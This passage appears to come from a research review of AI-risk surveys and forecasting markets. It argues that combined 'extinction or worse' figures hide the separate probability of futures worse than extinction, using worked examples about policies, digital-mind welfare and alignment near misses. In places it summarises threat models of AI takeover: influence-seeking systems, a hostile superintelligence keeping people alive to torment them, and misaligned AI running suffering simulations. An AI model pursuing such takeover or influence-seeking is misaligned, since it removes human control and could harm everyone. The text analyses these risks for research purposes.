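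Forecasters have more reason to understate the risk of extinction when a question closes soon, because they are more likely to be alive to receive their points if humanity survives. will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024) closes in 2036, when most of its forecasters can expect to be alive if humanity is not extinct. The forecast from 142 people was 2 percent in October 2025. Some of them may have lowered their answers for this reason, but we can't tell from the combined forecast. Someone replying in the comments of Astral Codex Ten, apparently on behalf of Metaculus, pointed out that nobody bets on the site and that it encourages people to give their true beliefs when extinction distorts the incentives. Metaculus therefore relies on honesty for these questions, as surveys do.

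On Manifold, traders who bet "yes" on human extinction can't collect if they are right, because they will be dead. Betting "no" is safe, but the pseudonymous forecaster Scrooge McDuck explains in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* that traders can earn better returns elsewhere than by locking up mana until a distant date, so few push an inflated price down. Scrooge McDuck concludes that these markets behave more like opinion polls. A commenter under Kendiukhov's *AI doom markets* calls them "mana-weighted polls", since people with more mana have more influence on the price.

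Traders can still profit on "yes" by selling before the question closes. Someone who buys at 5 percent can sell at 10 percent if others become more worried. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that AI will probably kill everyone, relied on this when he wrote a Manifold question about AI wiping out humanity before 2030. It is due to close without an answer in 2027, when everyone who traded gets their mana back. Until then, gains and losses count towards a trader's current wealth. When *Probability of AI-caused disaster* compared it with an ordinary question on the same event, Yudkowsky's stood at 13 percent and the ordinary one at 5 percent. The gap may reflect the better incentive, or Yudkowsky's question may attract people who share his views. Either way, its traders are predicting one another's opinions, and the question will close without an outcome to check them against.

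### Survivors who can't collect

A betting site may be unable to settle a question about an outcome worse than extinction properly, even if the outcome leaves people alive. Somebody still has to run the site, judge the question honestly and pay winners in something they can use. A regime that tortures most of humanity is unlikely to let Manifold's moderators report it, and a judge who depends on the regime may well resolve the question as "no".

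Let *q* be the probability of lasting misery, *r* the chance that the site and an honest judge survive it, and *v* the value of one mana to a winner in that world, compared with its value today. To a trader who plans to hold it until the end, a "yes" share is worth about

*q* × *r* × *v*.

If *q* is 3 percent, *r* is 5 percent and *v* is 10 percent, the price is 0.00015 mana. Anyone who read that price as a probability would get 0.015 percent instead of 3 percent.

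For extinction, *r* is zero, so the direction of the error is clear. For lasting misery, *r* and *v* are small but unknown, and a low price could mean either that the outcome is unlikely or that traders expect little benefit from winning. Markets should work best for the mildest bad futures, such as an ordinary authoritarian government, because people could still use the internet and spend money.

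### One market with "a fate worse than extinction"

A search of both sites found no substantial question with a separate probability for s-risk (outcomes worse than extinction). The closest was Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100...*, which had 17 traders and stood at 38 percent. Its creator promises to poll philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals, superintelligences and any other experts in 2100. Respondents will say what probability people in 2023 should have given to the claim that by 2075 humanity will be "extinct or have suffered a fate worse than extinction" because of AI. For this question, humanity includes any non-biological successors that people voluntarily became.

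So the only market that names these outcomes joins them to extinction with an "or". The 38 percent is a forecast of what experts will later consider a reasonable estimate, not a forecast that either outcome will happen. One commenter expected enormous hindsight bias, because the poll can take place only if humanity still exists. The list of experts also includes superintelligences, so if the survivors are living through a fate worse than extinction, the experts might include the superintelligences responsible for it.

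Two other markets include futures in which humanity survives but suffers, without naming them. In Manifold's *What's My P(doom) in 2025?*, seven traders bet on the probability of doom its creator would state. The creator defines doom as any future in which humans don't get long, fun lives and their deaths don't lead to such lives for other beings. This includes both permanent torment and extinction with nothing good to follow. Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* lists an international moratorium, an AI winter (a long slump in AI progress), benign superintelligence and "other" as answers. If everyone is dead, traders get their money back. Survival in torment would have to fall under "other", which stood at 23 percent but could just as well mean that AI progress was slower than expected.

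### Betting on a survey answer

A market can avoid the problem of paying traders after a disaster by resolving on what people say now. One Manifold market, for example, resolves on whether the next ESPAI median for "extremely bad" exceeds 5 percent. In May 2026 its probability was 69 percent, with 49 traders. AI Impacts had already collected the survey answers, so the traders were guessing a result that was already fixed.

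The incentives are sound, but a few answers could decide the payout. A median of exactly 5 percent counts as "no". An automated trader that bet on "no" when the price was 80 percent argued in its comment that respondents use 5 percent as a default for a small but real risk. Slightly more answers of 10 percent would have moved the 2022 median, so the price mostly estimates whether a few respondents near the middle chose a different round number.

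The market's payout also depends on ESPAI's combined category. If researchers came to think extinction was less likely and lasting misery was more likely by the same amount, their answers for the "extremely bad" option could stay the same, and so would the payout. A trader therefore couldn't profit from knowing how the probability is split between the two outcomes.

The title of Manifold's *ML researchers’ median probability of existential risk from AI* refers to existential risk, but its description gives ESPAI's 5 percent as a probability of human extinction. Its 14 traders expected the most recent survey at a major AI conference by June 2025 to report a median of 23 percent. One commenter explained that nobody corrected such a high number because, if the realistic range is only 5 to 35 percent, a trader has to commit a lot of mana for a small gain.

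## AI safety researchers' questions about the lost value of the future, and finer breakdowns

Nobody has to resolve a survey question afterwards, so researchers can ask directly how good the future will be. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two such questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. The recipients included researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Future of Humanity Institute.

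Both questions were about how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". They differed only in the reason for the loss.

| Reason for the loss | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity does not do enough technical AI safety research | 20% | about 30% |
| AI systems do not do what the people deploying them wanted or intended | 30% | about 40% |

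These numbers are far above ESPAI's 5 percent, but the respondents had chosen to work on AI risk and were asked about a broader outcome. Answers also varied by employer. The median on the second question was 70 percent among respondents from MIRI and 26 percent among those from OpenAI. Bensinger also warned that respondents knew he was worried about AI, which might have influenced their answers.

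### Measured from the top

The ESPAI question requires respondents who fear lasting misery to decide whether it is "similarly severe" to extinction. Bensinger's wording avoids this difficulty, because a miserable future is clearly worth far less than a good one.

However, respondents are asked only whether the future falls far short of a good one, and neither question involves comparing it with an empty one. For the first question, Bensinger suggested comparing our future with that of a similar world that makes a huge effort on AI safety, such as ten thousand top researchers working for the equivalent of 200 years.

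If the best achievable future has a value of 100 and an empty future has a value of 0, the share of value lost in a given future is 100 minus that future's value, divided by 100.

| Future | Value | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| Mediocre: people live fairly well but achieve very little of what they could | 5 | 95% |
| Empty: nobody exists | 0 | 100% |
| Hellish: as bad as the best future is good | −100 | 200% |

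All three are drastically worse than they could have been, so all three count equally towards the answer.

One respondent, who answered 20 percent to both questions, commented that the phrase could describe a great future that might have been far better, or one in which "we destroy the world" or the future has very negative value. They would have given a higher number for the first reading and a lower one for the second, so they tried to choose a number in between, and readers can't recover either probability from it.

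Other respondents worried about futures that the people in them might enjoy. One counted a world where AI gradually changes what people want into something arbitrary and then gives it to them, though they doubted it was a central example. Another mentioned a drug that leaves humanity content to live like monks. Both answered 50 percent to the second question. Such contented worlds have little in common with permanent torture, and we can't tell how much of either answer was for them.

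### How much is "drastically"?

When Bensinger published the results, a reader asked whether the loss was supposed to be relative or absolute. A future 99.9 percent as good as possible has lost almost nothing in relative terms. But if the best future contains trillions upon trillions of happy lives, the missing 0.1 percent is an enormous number of lives, and that loss could reasonably be called drastic.

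Bensinger replied that he had meant a large relative loss. No respondent had told him the phrase was unclear in this way, though he accepted that somebody could misread a question without commenting on it. (The reader who raised the point was not an AI safety researcher and so was outside the group he had surveyed.)

People who agreed that the loss was relative still disagreed about how large it had to be. Bensinger said he would count the loss of 10 percent of the galaxies humanity could reach as an existential catastrophe. Another commenter thought "drastically" more naturally meant losing well over half, and pointed to Ord's view that very little of humanity's potential remains after an existential catastrophe. Bensinger had left the threshold vague partly because he expected most failures with very advanced AI to lose at least 98 percent of the future's value, which would make the choice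 between a 10 percent and a 90 percent threshold matter little.

Readers suggested asking about several thresholds, such as losses of 1, 10, 50, 90 and 99 percent of the future's value. These would have separated mildly disappointing futures from nearly worthless ones, but not an empty future from a hellish one, since both lose more than 99 percent. Only a threshold above 100 percent would have separated those two.

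Another suggestion was to ask what fraction of the future's value respondents expected to be lost on average. This does give worse futures more weight, but it still yields a single number. A researcher who sees a 12 percent chance of extinction, and otherwise expects the best possible future, would answer 12 percent. One who sees a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 1 percent chance of the hellish future in the table would expect to lose

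0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.12,

and would give the same answer.

### Five scenarios and "other"

A slightly earlier survey tried to find out which kinds of AI catastrophe researchers had in mind. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) invited 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020 and received 75 responses. According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the results, the median respondent put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 10 percent. Answers ranged from 0.1 to 100 percent.

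The survey used Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe and specified that it included cases in which humanity survives but permanently falls far short of its potential. One of the organisers later wrote that some respondents might still have taken the term to mean extinction, because people often don't read clarifications. The blog post also replaces existential catastrophe with extinction when it concludes that most people in the field put a low probability, about 10 percent, on unaligned AI causing "human extinction".

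Respondents then assumed that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened and estimated the probability of five scenarios:

- Superintelligence: a single AI system that is hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to take over the world, and the future contains very little of what we value.
- Influence-seeking: developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence. The systems later fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
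- Easy-to-measure goals: AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some influence.
- War: developments in AI worsen a war between humans, which causes the catastrophe.
- Misuse: somebody intentionally uses AI in a way that causes the catastrophe, outside such a war.

The medians for the five scenarios were all between 10 and 12.5 percent. A sixth option, "other scenarios", had the highest median, 20 percent.

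The scenarios differ in how the catastrophe comes about, so a future of lasting suffering could fall under almost any of them. A hostile AI system that keeps people alive to torment them belongs under superintelligence, since such a future contains very little of what we value. The third scenario best fits a future in which AI systems run billions of suffering digital minds because suffering improves some measurable output. A war could end with a victor who tortures the losing side forever.

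Misuse is an especially mixed category. The blog post's examples include terrorists who destroy the world with new weapons, which might leave nobody alive, and a dictatorship that uses AI to crush dissent and entrench itself forever, which requires living subjects. A respondent who gave misuse 15 percent might have been thinking of either.

Invitees included researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, so at least some of them worked on s-risks. They might have put suffering outcomes under "other". Several respondents described their other scenarios in comments, and Clarke and colleagues report that most of these scenarios had never been written up publicly. The shortened results they published omit the comments, so they do not show how many described suffering. The organisers offered to share a fuller version on request.

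The respondents were not very sure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 6 (the certainty one has about a fair die). The organisers had asked them not to estimate any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. A survey about lasting misery could use the same rule, but might then have few answers to report.

When respondents estimated the overall risk, the survey offered fourteen choices below 10 percent, starting at 0.0001 percent, but only two above 90 percent. Bensinger criticised this because he thought it might make low answers seem normal. Such small steps would be very useful for a question about futures worse than extinction, where some people will want to answer 1 percent and others one in a million, but the survey offered them only for existential catastrophe as a whole.

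### One person's "doom"

Outside formal surveys, people who discuss AI risk often compare their "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom. The term has no fixed definition. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, uses it for the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI, and contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99 percent, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Those two would surely disagree under any definition, but when estimates are less extreme, it is often hard to tell whether people expect different futures or just define the term differently.

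Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said on a podcast that his p(doom) was about 12 percent and that he saw at least a 9 percent chance of extinction by 2050. A commenter who discussed these numbers online gave a similar chance of extinction by 2050, 10 percent, but had a p(doom) of 60 percent. Outcomes other than extinction by 2050 made up at most about 3 percentage points of Buterin's p(doom) and 50 points of the commenter's. Those 50 points could cover extinction after 2050, a future in which people live on under AI rule, or both.

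Definitions also differ in which causes they count. Another writer used p(doom) for the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, and put it at 2.6 percent. The same writer gave a higher chance, perhaps 8 percent, that AI would be involved in extinction or permanent disempowerment in some other way. If p(doom) covered these outcomes regardless of cause, this writer's figure would be roughly four times as high. The 2.6 percent also excludes a permanent human dictatorship, one of the likelier sources of a future worse than extinction.

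Despite its title, Field's paper reports no p(doom) figures from its respondents. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements about AI on a five-point scale. About 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate such risks. Since these shares add up to 120 percent, at least a fifth of the respondents seem to have agreed with both.

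That combination is coherent but hard to interpret, because neither statement defines what counts as catastrophic. Some respondents wrote about AI destroying humanity. One thought the biggest misconception was that catastrophic risk comes from rogue AI, when it might come from slow harms to society, such as fake news, rising inequality and more frequent military confrontations. If Field had collected a p(doom) from each of them, the average would also have combined these meanings.

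### Christiano's separate figures

In 2023, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano published separate estimates for several kinds of bad outcome because people kept misinterpreting numbers he had quoted on a podcast. He distinguished extinction from a bad future, and wrote that he saw a good chance of bad futures without extinction.

His main estimates were a 22 percent chance of an AI takeover, a 20 percent chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI being built, and a 46 percent chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within those ten years. He defined powerful AI as AI that can make human labour obsolete. A takeover meant that AI systems govern the world and that humans failed to build systems that share their values or care much about helping them. He added that a takeover need not kill anyone or even lead to an objectively terrible future.

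The three headline figures overlap, since an AI takeover may kill most people. But Christiano gave enough detail to rearrange them into outcomes that exclude one another:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover, and most humans die within ten years | 11% |
| AI takeover, but most humans do not die within ten years | 11% |
| Most humans die within ten years for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
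| Humanity irreversibly damages its future in some other way | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

The second and fourth rows add up to 26 percent, more than half of his total for an irreversibly damaged future. So Christiano thought that if humanity ruined its future, most people would probably still be alive after ten years. A survey that asked him only about mass death would have missed that 26 percent.

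This breakdown is much more informative than a single p(doom), but none of its rows isolates outcomes worse than extinction. The row for takeover without mass death could include both the comfortable reserve and permanent torment. Christiano's examples for the 15 percent were humanity driving itself crazy, creating a permanent dystopia and making unwise commitments, and only the dystopia sounds like it might be worse than nobody existing. The rows in which most humans die could also include a tormented minority, because he used "most" to mean more than half.

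Three of his readers asked for figures that the post doesn't give. One asked how the dystopias without mass death were distributed, since there is an enormous difference between Orwell's *1984* and torture made as efficient as possible. Another asked for the probability that people would survive but be unable to kill themselves. That distinction is interesting because a person who can choose to die has at least some limit on how bad their life can get. A third asked for the probability of an s-risk.

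A commenter with a similar overall view gave 31 percent to doom, 36 percent to a fine outcome and 33 percent to whatever fitted none of the categories. In about half of the takeovers this person pictured, many humans ended up living reasonable lives. It is unusual, and rather honest, to leave so much probability outside the categories. Respondents to ESPAI's five-option question have to spread all their probability over the given options, even if they suspect that none of them will fit the real future well.

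Christiano asked readers not to take his numbers too seriously, saying that they had half a significant figure and that he might answer 50 percent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after. If a person's estimate of a total probability varies that much, their estimate of a small part of it may be uncertain by a factor of ten or more. Knowing whether they lean towards 5 percent or 0.05 percent could still be useful.

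### A scale with an empty universe in the middle

In 2022, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger graded possible futures by how good they would be, from "strong utopia" to "strong dystopia", with an empty universe as one of the dividing lines. A future worse than an empty universe is a strong dystopia if it is about as bad as physically possible, and a weak dystopia otherwise. Together, these two grades isolate outcomes worse than extinction, which no answer option in ESPAI or the Clarke survey does.

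The scale also covers what happens after humans are gone. If an AI system kills everyone and fills space with machinery that feels nothing, the result is about as good as an empty universe and falls near the middle of the scale. If it kills everyone and then runs simulations full of suffering, the result is a dystopia.

A drawback of this scale is that a grade depends partly on the grader's values, whereas Christiano's questions are mostly about what will happen. Two researchers who expect the same future, such as Daniel's universe that is one quarter suffering, could therefore give very different probabilities for "dystopia".

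### Will digital minds have good lives?

Survey questions about the effect of AI "on humanity" leave out any suffering by the machines. Caviola and Saad (2025) asked about it directly in *Futures with Digital Minds*. They defined digital minds as computer systems capable of subjective experience, and told participants to consider only those whose capacity for welfare was at least roughly that of a typical human.

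Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. Of these, 18 were digital minds researchers, 18 worked on AI research and policy, 7 were professional forecasters and 20 were philosophers, cognitive scientists or other academics. The remaining four claimed no specific expertise. The median participant gave a 50 percent chance that someone would create a digital mind by 2050 and a 65 percent chance by 2100. Caviola and Saad caution that they probably recruited too many people who find digital minds likely or important.

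For the welfare question, participants assumed that the first digital mind would be a machine learning system created by 2040. They judged the total welfare of all digital minds ten years later on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive). Among the 52 who answered, the median was 5 and the mean 4.4. About 20 percent, or roughly ten people, expected the total to be negative.

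The optimists argued that developers might design digital minds to be happy, that happy ones might work or sell better, and that digital minds might be able to change whatever made them unhappy. The pessimists expected people to treat digital minds as tools and the law to give them no protection. They also feared that training might be painful, and that many digital minds would do monotonous work for as long as they ran.

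Whether digital minds' lives are good or bad could matter a great deal because there might be so many of them. The median participant thought that within five years of the first digital mind, their total capacity for welfare could equal that of a billion humans. Participants were more doubtful about "super-beneficiaries", single digital minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare, who could also suffer a thousand times as much as a person. The median estimate was that they would account for 7.5 percent of digital welfare after ten years.

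The 20 percent is the nearest thing in any of these surveys to a count of experts who expect more suffering than happiness in some large population. It is a share of respondents, though, not a probability. The question also asked about welfare "in expectation", which can hide a small chance of something dreadful. A participant might see a 90 percent chance that digital minds are mildly happy, at +1, and a 10 percent chance that they are in agony, at −5. The expected value is

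0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4,

so this participant would answer on the positive side of neutral.

A negative total for digital minds need not make the whole future worse than extinction either. If eight billion human lives count +1 each, and digital minds with the combined capacity of one billion humans count −1 per human equivalent, the total is +7 billion. If the digital population later grows a hundredfold and stays just as unhappy, the total falls to −92 billion. The question covers only the first ten years, when these two futures may still look the same.

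In Field's survey, about 57 percent of respondents agreed that some AI systems, now or in the future, may have a welfare of their own that people should care about, and 21 percent disagreed. Field did not ask whether that welfare would be good or bad.

### The missing probability of an s-risk

A search for published probabilities of s-risks found none with a stated definition and basis. People have mostly compared s-risks with extinction in words, and the comparisons conflict. In his 2017 talk, Daniel argued that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction from AI. Some people at the institute that became the Center on Long-Term Risk thought extreme suffering might be more likely than extinction, though this depended on many assumptions. A respondent to a forum question about the relative likelihoods considered s-risks much less likely than either extinction or successful alignment.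 A reader who puts extinction at 5 percent could interpret these views as s-risk probabilities of 4 percent, 6 percent and 0.1 percent, respectively.

The person who had asked on the forum then requested a rough order of magnitude, such as one in a thousand or one in a million. There is little to base an estimate on. A separate forum post about s-risks to people alive today explains that researchers understand too little about what goals an advanced AI system would have, so they can't say how often those goals would involve keeping humans alive and suffering.

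That post lists ways an s-risk could happen more often than by pure chance. Developers might try to give an AI system human values and get one important detail wrong. Training might accidentally produce a spiteful system, or a system might run simulations of conscious beings because they are useful for another purpose. An AI might also obey a cruel person. These mechanisms make an s-risk more plausible, but each would need its own probability before anyone could add them up, and the post leaves the overall probability uncertain.

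The definition of an s-risk also makes it harder to give a number. The Center on Long-Term Risk counts suffering that is significant relative to expected future suffering. A respondent must first estimate how much suffering to expect, and that estimate already includes the terrible futures, weighted by how likely they are. Someone who expects vast suffering in almost any future would set a higher bar than an optimist, and so might leave out a future that the optimist counts. The older definition, which compared suffering with that in Earth's history, is easier to apply.

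Embarrassment may also play a part. One person who took the Clarke survey recalled feeling odd about answering 65 percent when they expected respected colleagues to say 10 percent. They worried about making themselves and their community look weird, even though they believed the survey was anonymous. A researcher who privately gives permanent mass torture a 2 percent chance might be even more embarrassed, especially if the estimate would appear under their own name.

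## What a combined figure cannot show

None of the main surveys and forecasting questions about AI gives a separate probability for outcomes worse than extinction. Some include them in a combined figure, some leave them out, and others are unclear about whether these outcomes count.

| Survey or question | Outcomes worse than extinction | Can non-human suffering count? |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, "existential catastrophe" | Probably absorbed | Not on a strict reading |
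| ESPAI, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | Probably absorbed | Not on a strict reading |
| ESPAI, extinction or similar disempowerment | Ambiguous | No |
| XPT and LEAP, death counts | Left out, unless enough people die | No |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, extinction or collapse | Mostly left out | No |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, eleven futures | Spread over several options | No |
| Metaculus, extinction and the Ragnarök series | Left out, unless enough people die | No |
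| Metaculus, "positive transition" | Ambiguous | Only if widely held ideals cover it |
| Metaculus and Manifold, five AI worlds | Ambiguous | Unclear |
| Metaculus, "extremely negative for humanity" | Absorbed | Not on a strict reading |
| Manifold, "a fate worse than extinction" | Absorbed | Only for successors that people chose to become |
| Bensinger, lost value of the future | Absorbed | Yes |
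| Clarke and colleagues, existential catastrophe | Absorbed | Possibly |
| Caviola and Saad, welfare of digital minds | Not asked | Yes, for digital minds |

The last column matters because humans may flourish while other minds suffer. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that aligning AI with current social values could lock in society's moral blind spots.

### Anything from zero to *p*

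Suppose a survey reports a probability *p* for "extinction or worse", and every respondent understood the phrase in the same way. If *w* is the part of *p* that belongs to the worse outcomes, all we can conclude is that

0 ≤ *w* ≤ *p*.

If *p* is 5 percent, the respondents may expect only extinction, only lasting misery, or any mixture of the two.

The general version of ESPAI's disempowerment question has a mean answer of 16.2 percent, with a standard error of about 0.6 points. The part of that mean for outcomes worse than extinction could be anything from 0 to 16.2 percent. Four times as many answers would halve the standard error but would not narrow this range.

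Even that range is reliable only if everyone counted the worse outcomes. If respondents leave them out, as Clara did, the probability they give to those outcomes can be larger than *p*.

A combined figure can also stay the same when the probabilities people give to each outcome change. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) describes her sense that people who give great weight to the distant future now pay more attention to AI risks other than extinction than they used to. The possible reasons she lists include more promising alignment research and concerns about how the United States is governed. If AI researchers had shifted in a similar way, from 4.5 percent for extinction and 0.5 percent for lasting misery in 2016 to 2.5 percent for each in 2023, ESPAI's median for "extremely bad" would have been 5 percent in both years, which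 is what the survey found.

### A policy that improves the combined figure

Suppose a government is considering a policy with these effects:

| Outcome | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 4% | 2% |
| Worse than extinction | 0.5% | 1% |
| Combined | 4.5% | 3% |
| Good future | 95.5% | 97% |

The combined risk falls by a third. To find out whether the policy makes things better overall, let a good future count 1, extinction 0 and the worse outcome −*k*. The policy adds 1.5 percentage points to the chance of a good future and 0.5 points to the chance of the worse outcome, so the change in expected value, in hundredths, is

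1.5 − 0.5*k*.

The policy helps only if *k* is below 3. It gains 1 hundredth if *k* is 1 and loses 3.5 hundredths if *k* is 10. The combined figure improves by the same amount in both cases.

If *k* is 3, an empty future is exactly as good as a gamble with a 75% chance of a good future and a 25% chance of the worse outcome. Anyone who would choose the empty future over that gamble should oppose the policy.

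More generally, a policy that lowers the probability of extinction by *a* and raises the probability of the worse outcome by *b* helps as long as *k* is less than *a*/*b* − 1. Readers need to know *a* and *b* separately to check this, and a combined figure gives only their difference.

A second policy might cut extinction from 4 to 2.75 percent and the worse outcome from 0.5 to 0.25 percent. The combined risk again falls from 4.5 to 3 percent, but this policy's benefit is 1.5 + 0.25*k*, so it helps whatever *k* is. Someone who saw only the combined figures would have no reason to prefer it to the first policy.

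Some people would reject the first policy without estimating *k*. Knutsson concludes that measures to prevent extinction should generally not increase the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. He thinks it is especially hard to justify exposing people to extreme suffering, without their consent, for someone else's benefit. His rule requires separate estimates too, because the combined risk can fall even when the risk of suffering rises.

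The example also treats all extinctions as equally bad. The essay *Varieties of doom* distinguishes an AI that fills the universe with something worthless from a humanlike AI species that kills us and then colonises the universe. It values the second future at 70 percent of one in which humans colonise the universe. If every extinction in the example were of the second kind and counted as 0.7 instead of 0, the gain would shrink to 0.1 − 0.5*k*, and the policy would help only if *k* were below 0.2.

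*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) uses a similar example to argue against Bostrom's rule of thumb that people who want to do the most good should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. In the example, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 percent to 0, but its authoritarian control would permanently make the future 5 percent less valuable. The expected value of the future is 0.95 with this government and 0.99 without it, but Bostrom's rule still favours the government.

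The paper divides an action's effect into the part that comes from changing the probability of catastrophe and the part that comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens. For the world government, these are +0.01 and −0.05. The formula has no term for how bad a catastrophe is, so for the first policy above it would include the gain of 1.5 hundredths but leave out the loss of 0.5*k*. That policy makes catastrophes rarer, but raises the share of them that are worse than extinction from one in nine to one in three.

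### Why preventing extinction can increase suffering

If people survive for longer, there is more time for something terrible to happen to them. *Conflicting effects of existential risk mitigation* illustrates this with a simple model. In each period, humanity has a 20*c* chance of going extinct and a *c* chance of falling into astronomical suffering, where *c* is some small number, and it can't leave either state. The probability that humanity eventually ends up in astronomical suffering is then

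*c* / (20*c* + *c*) = 1/21, or about 4.8 percent.

If work on preventing extinction cuts the extinction risk from 20*c* to 10*c* and the risk of astronomical suffering stays at *c*, the eventual probability of astronomical suffering rises to 1/11, or about 9.1 percent. If work on preventing suffering instead cuts that risk from *c* to 0.5*c* and the extinction risk stays at 20*c*, the probability falls to about 2.4 percent.

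Over one period, however, the combined risk falls from 21*c* to 11*c* with work on extinction, and only to 20.5*c* with work on suffering. A survey with a near deadline and a combined category would therefore make work on extinction look far better than work on suffering.

The model uses invented numbers, as noted in its description. It also assumes that the risks never change, so humanity is certain to meet one of the two fates eventually. If civilisation becomes safe after a few centuries, preventing extinction will add much less suffering than in the model.

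Gloor's *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (2018) considers which real efforts might involve this trade-off. He guesses there is an 80 to 93 percent chance that a nuclear war or an engineered plague would only delay space colonisation, because survivors would rebuild. Preventing all such disasters would therefore make colonisation, and whatever suffering it brings, some 10 to 20 percent more likely. It would also make the world more stable, but he tentatively thinks this would not make up for the added risk of suffering, at least for people who care mainly about avoiding terrible outcomes.

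Gloor reaches a different conclusion about AI, considering alignment work probably positive even on views that focus on suffering, though its possible results vary widely. He argues that a misaligned superintelligence that wiped out humanity would probably colonise space itself and might create suffering minds as workers or in simulations, so preventing such a takeover could reduce both extinction and suffering. *AI alignment researchers may have a comparative advantage* argues more cautiously that alignment work may increase some kinds of s-risk while reducing others.

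AI that reliably obeys people could increase suffering if the wrong people control it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They think alignment methods could in principle avoid this drawback, and that good governance is essential. A technique that made AI less likely to kill everyone but made a regime of torture easier to run would have the same kinds of effects as the first policy.

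### Near misses in alignment

Some writers worry that an AI system with almost the right goals could be more dangerous than one with completely wrong goals. Brian Tomasik, on the website Reducing Suffering, calls this a "near miss". An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has no particular reason to create minds. One that has learned most of what humans value may create a great many, and those minds may suffer if its goals are wrong in some important way.

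Tomasik's simplest example is a sign error. Developers give an AI a perfect description of human values and tell it to maximise them, but a fault reverses the sign, so the AI pursues the worst possible future. Tomasik considers this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. In a milder example, people ask for as many happy minds as possible, but the AI's idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it fills the universe with minds that have severe depression or anxiety.

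People make similar mistakes with each other. In 2016, an aide on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign meant to tell colleagues that a hacker's email was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", which did harm that gibberish would not have done.

Tomasik describes the risk of a near miss as a curve. The risk is close to zero with no alignment research, because nobody has pointed the AI towards human values, and zero with perfect alignment. It peaks somewhere in between, so whether more research raises or lowers the risk depends on which side of the peak we are on.

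Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, argues that developers should keep an AI's design far away from any design that would lead to a fate worse than death. One way is to withhold a full description of human values from an early system, because that description would also identify what people most want to avoid.

In *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks* (MichaelStJules, 2021), two forum users disagree about whether better alignment would increase or reduce suffering. One of them, steve2152, compares alignment to darts. The bullseye is a good future, some areas around it score far below zero, and missing the board scores zero. If AI developers would otherwise miss the board, improving their aim could be harmful. But steve2152 expects them to hit it anyway, since everyone wants an AI to do roughly what they ask, so better aim should reduce suffering.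 MichaelStJules is not convinced, because an AI that is closer to human values may also be more interested in creating sentient beings.

Commenters on *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* disagreed about what is likely to happen if humanity avoids extinction. One thought the most likely outcome is a near miss with a large amount of suffering. Another objected that failed alignment usually kills everyone, so if people are still alive, alignment has probably succeeded.

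The disagreement depends largely on how likely full alignment is. Suppose that 5 percent of failures leave people alive. If alignment has a 30 percent chance of success, the probability that it has failed, given that people survive, is

0.7 × 0.05 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 10 percent.

If alignment has only a 1 percent chance of success, the same calculation gives about 83 percent. The first commenter thought full alignment was extremely unlikely, and also that many partial failures would leave people alive. Some of those failures could be better than extinction.

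Tomasik is unsure whether near misses are more dangerous overall. An AI that has learned most human values may at least have learned to avoid torture, whereas one that aims only to make paperclips would have no reason to avoid simulating minds in agony if that helped it make more. A fall in a combined probability wouldn't help show which is more dangerous, because better alignment could lower that probability on either side of the peak.

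### Reasons to keep a single category

A single number is quick to ask for and easy to remember. *Varieties of doom* mentions that some people defend p(doom) as shorthand for whether someone takes the risk seriously at all, and AI Impacts has defended its own broad wording on similar grounds. The essay objects that people then use the number to argue for particular policies. Someone in 1900 might have given a 20 percent chance of "doom" from the greenhouse effect without agreeing that governments should ban industrial machinery.

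A shorthand also works only if people use it the same way. In a discussion of *Mediocre AI safety as existential risk*, one forum user wanted a word for "existential or worse". Others agreed that "x-risk" already covers both, but one of them noted that people often use it only for existential risks that are not s-risks.

A survey with no separate option for outcomes worse than extinction cannot show that they are very unlikely. They may be too unlikely to show up in a survey, since most people answer in round numbers and could easily round 0.5 percent down to zero. Sotala and Gloor argue that s-risks are comparable to extinction in both severity and probability, but others disagree.

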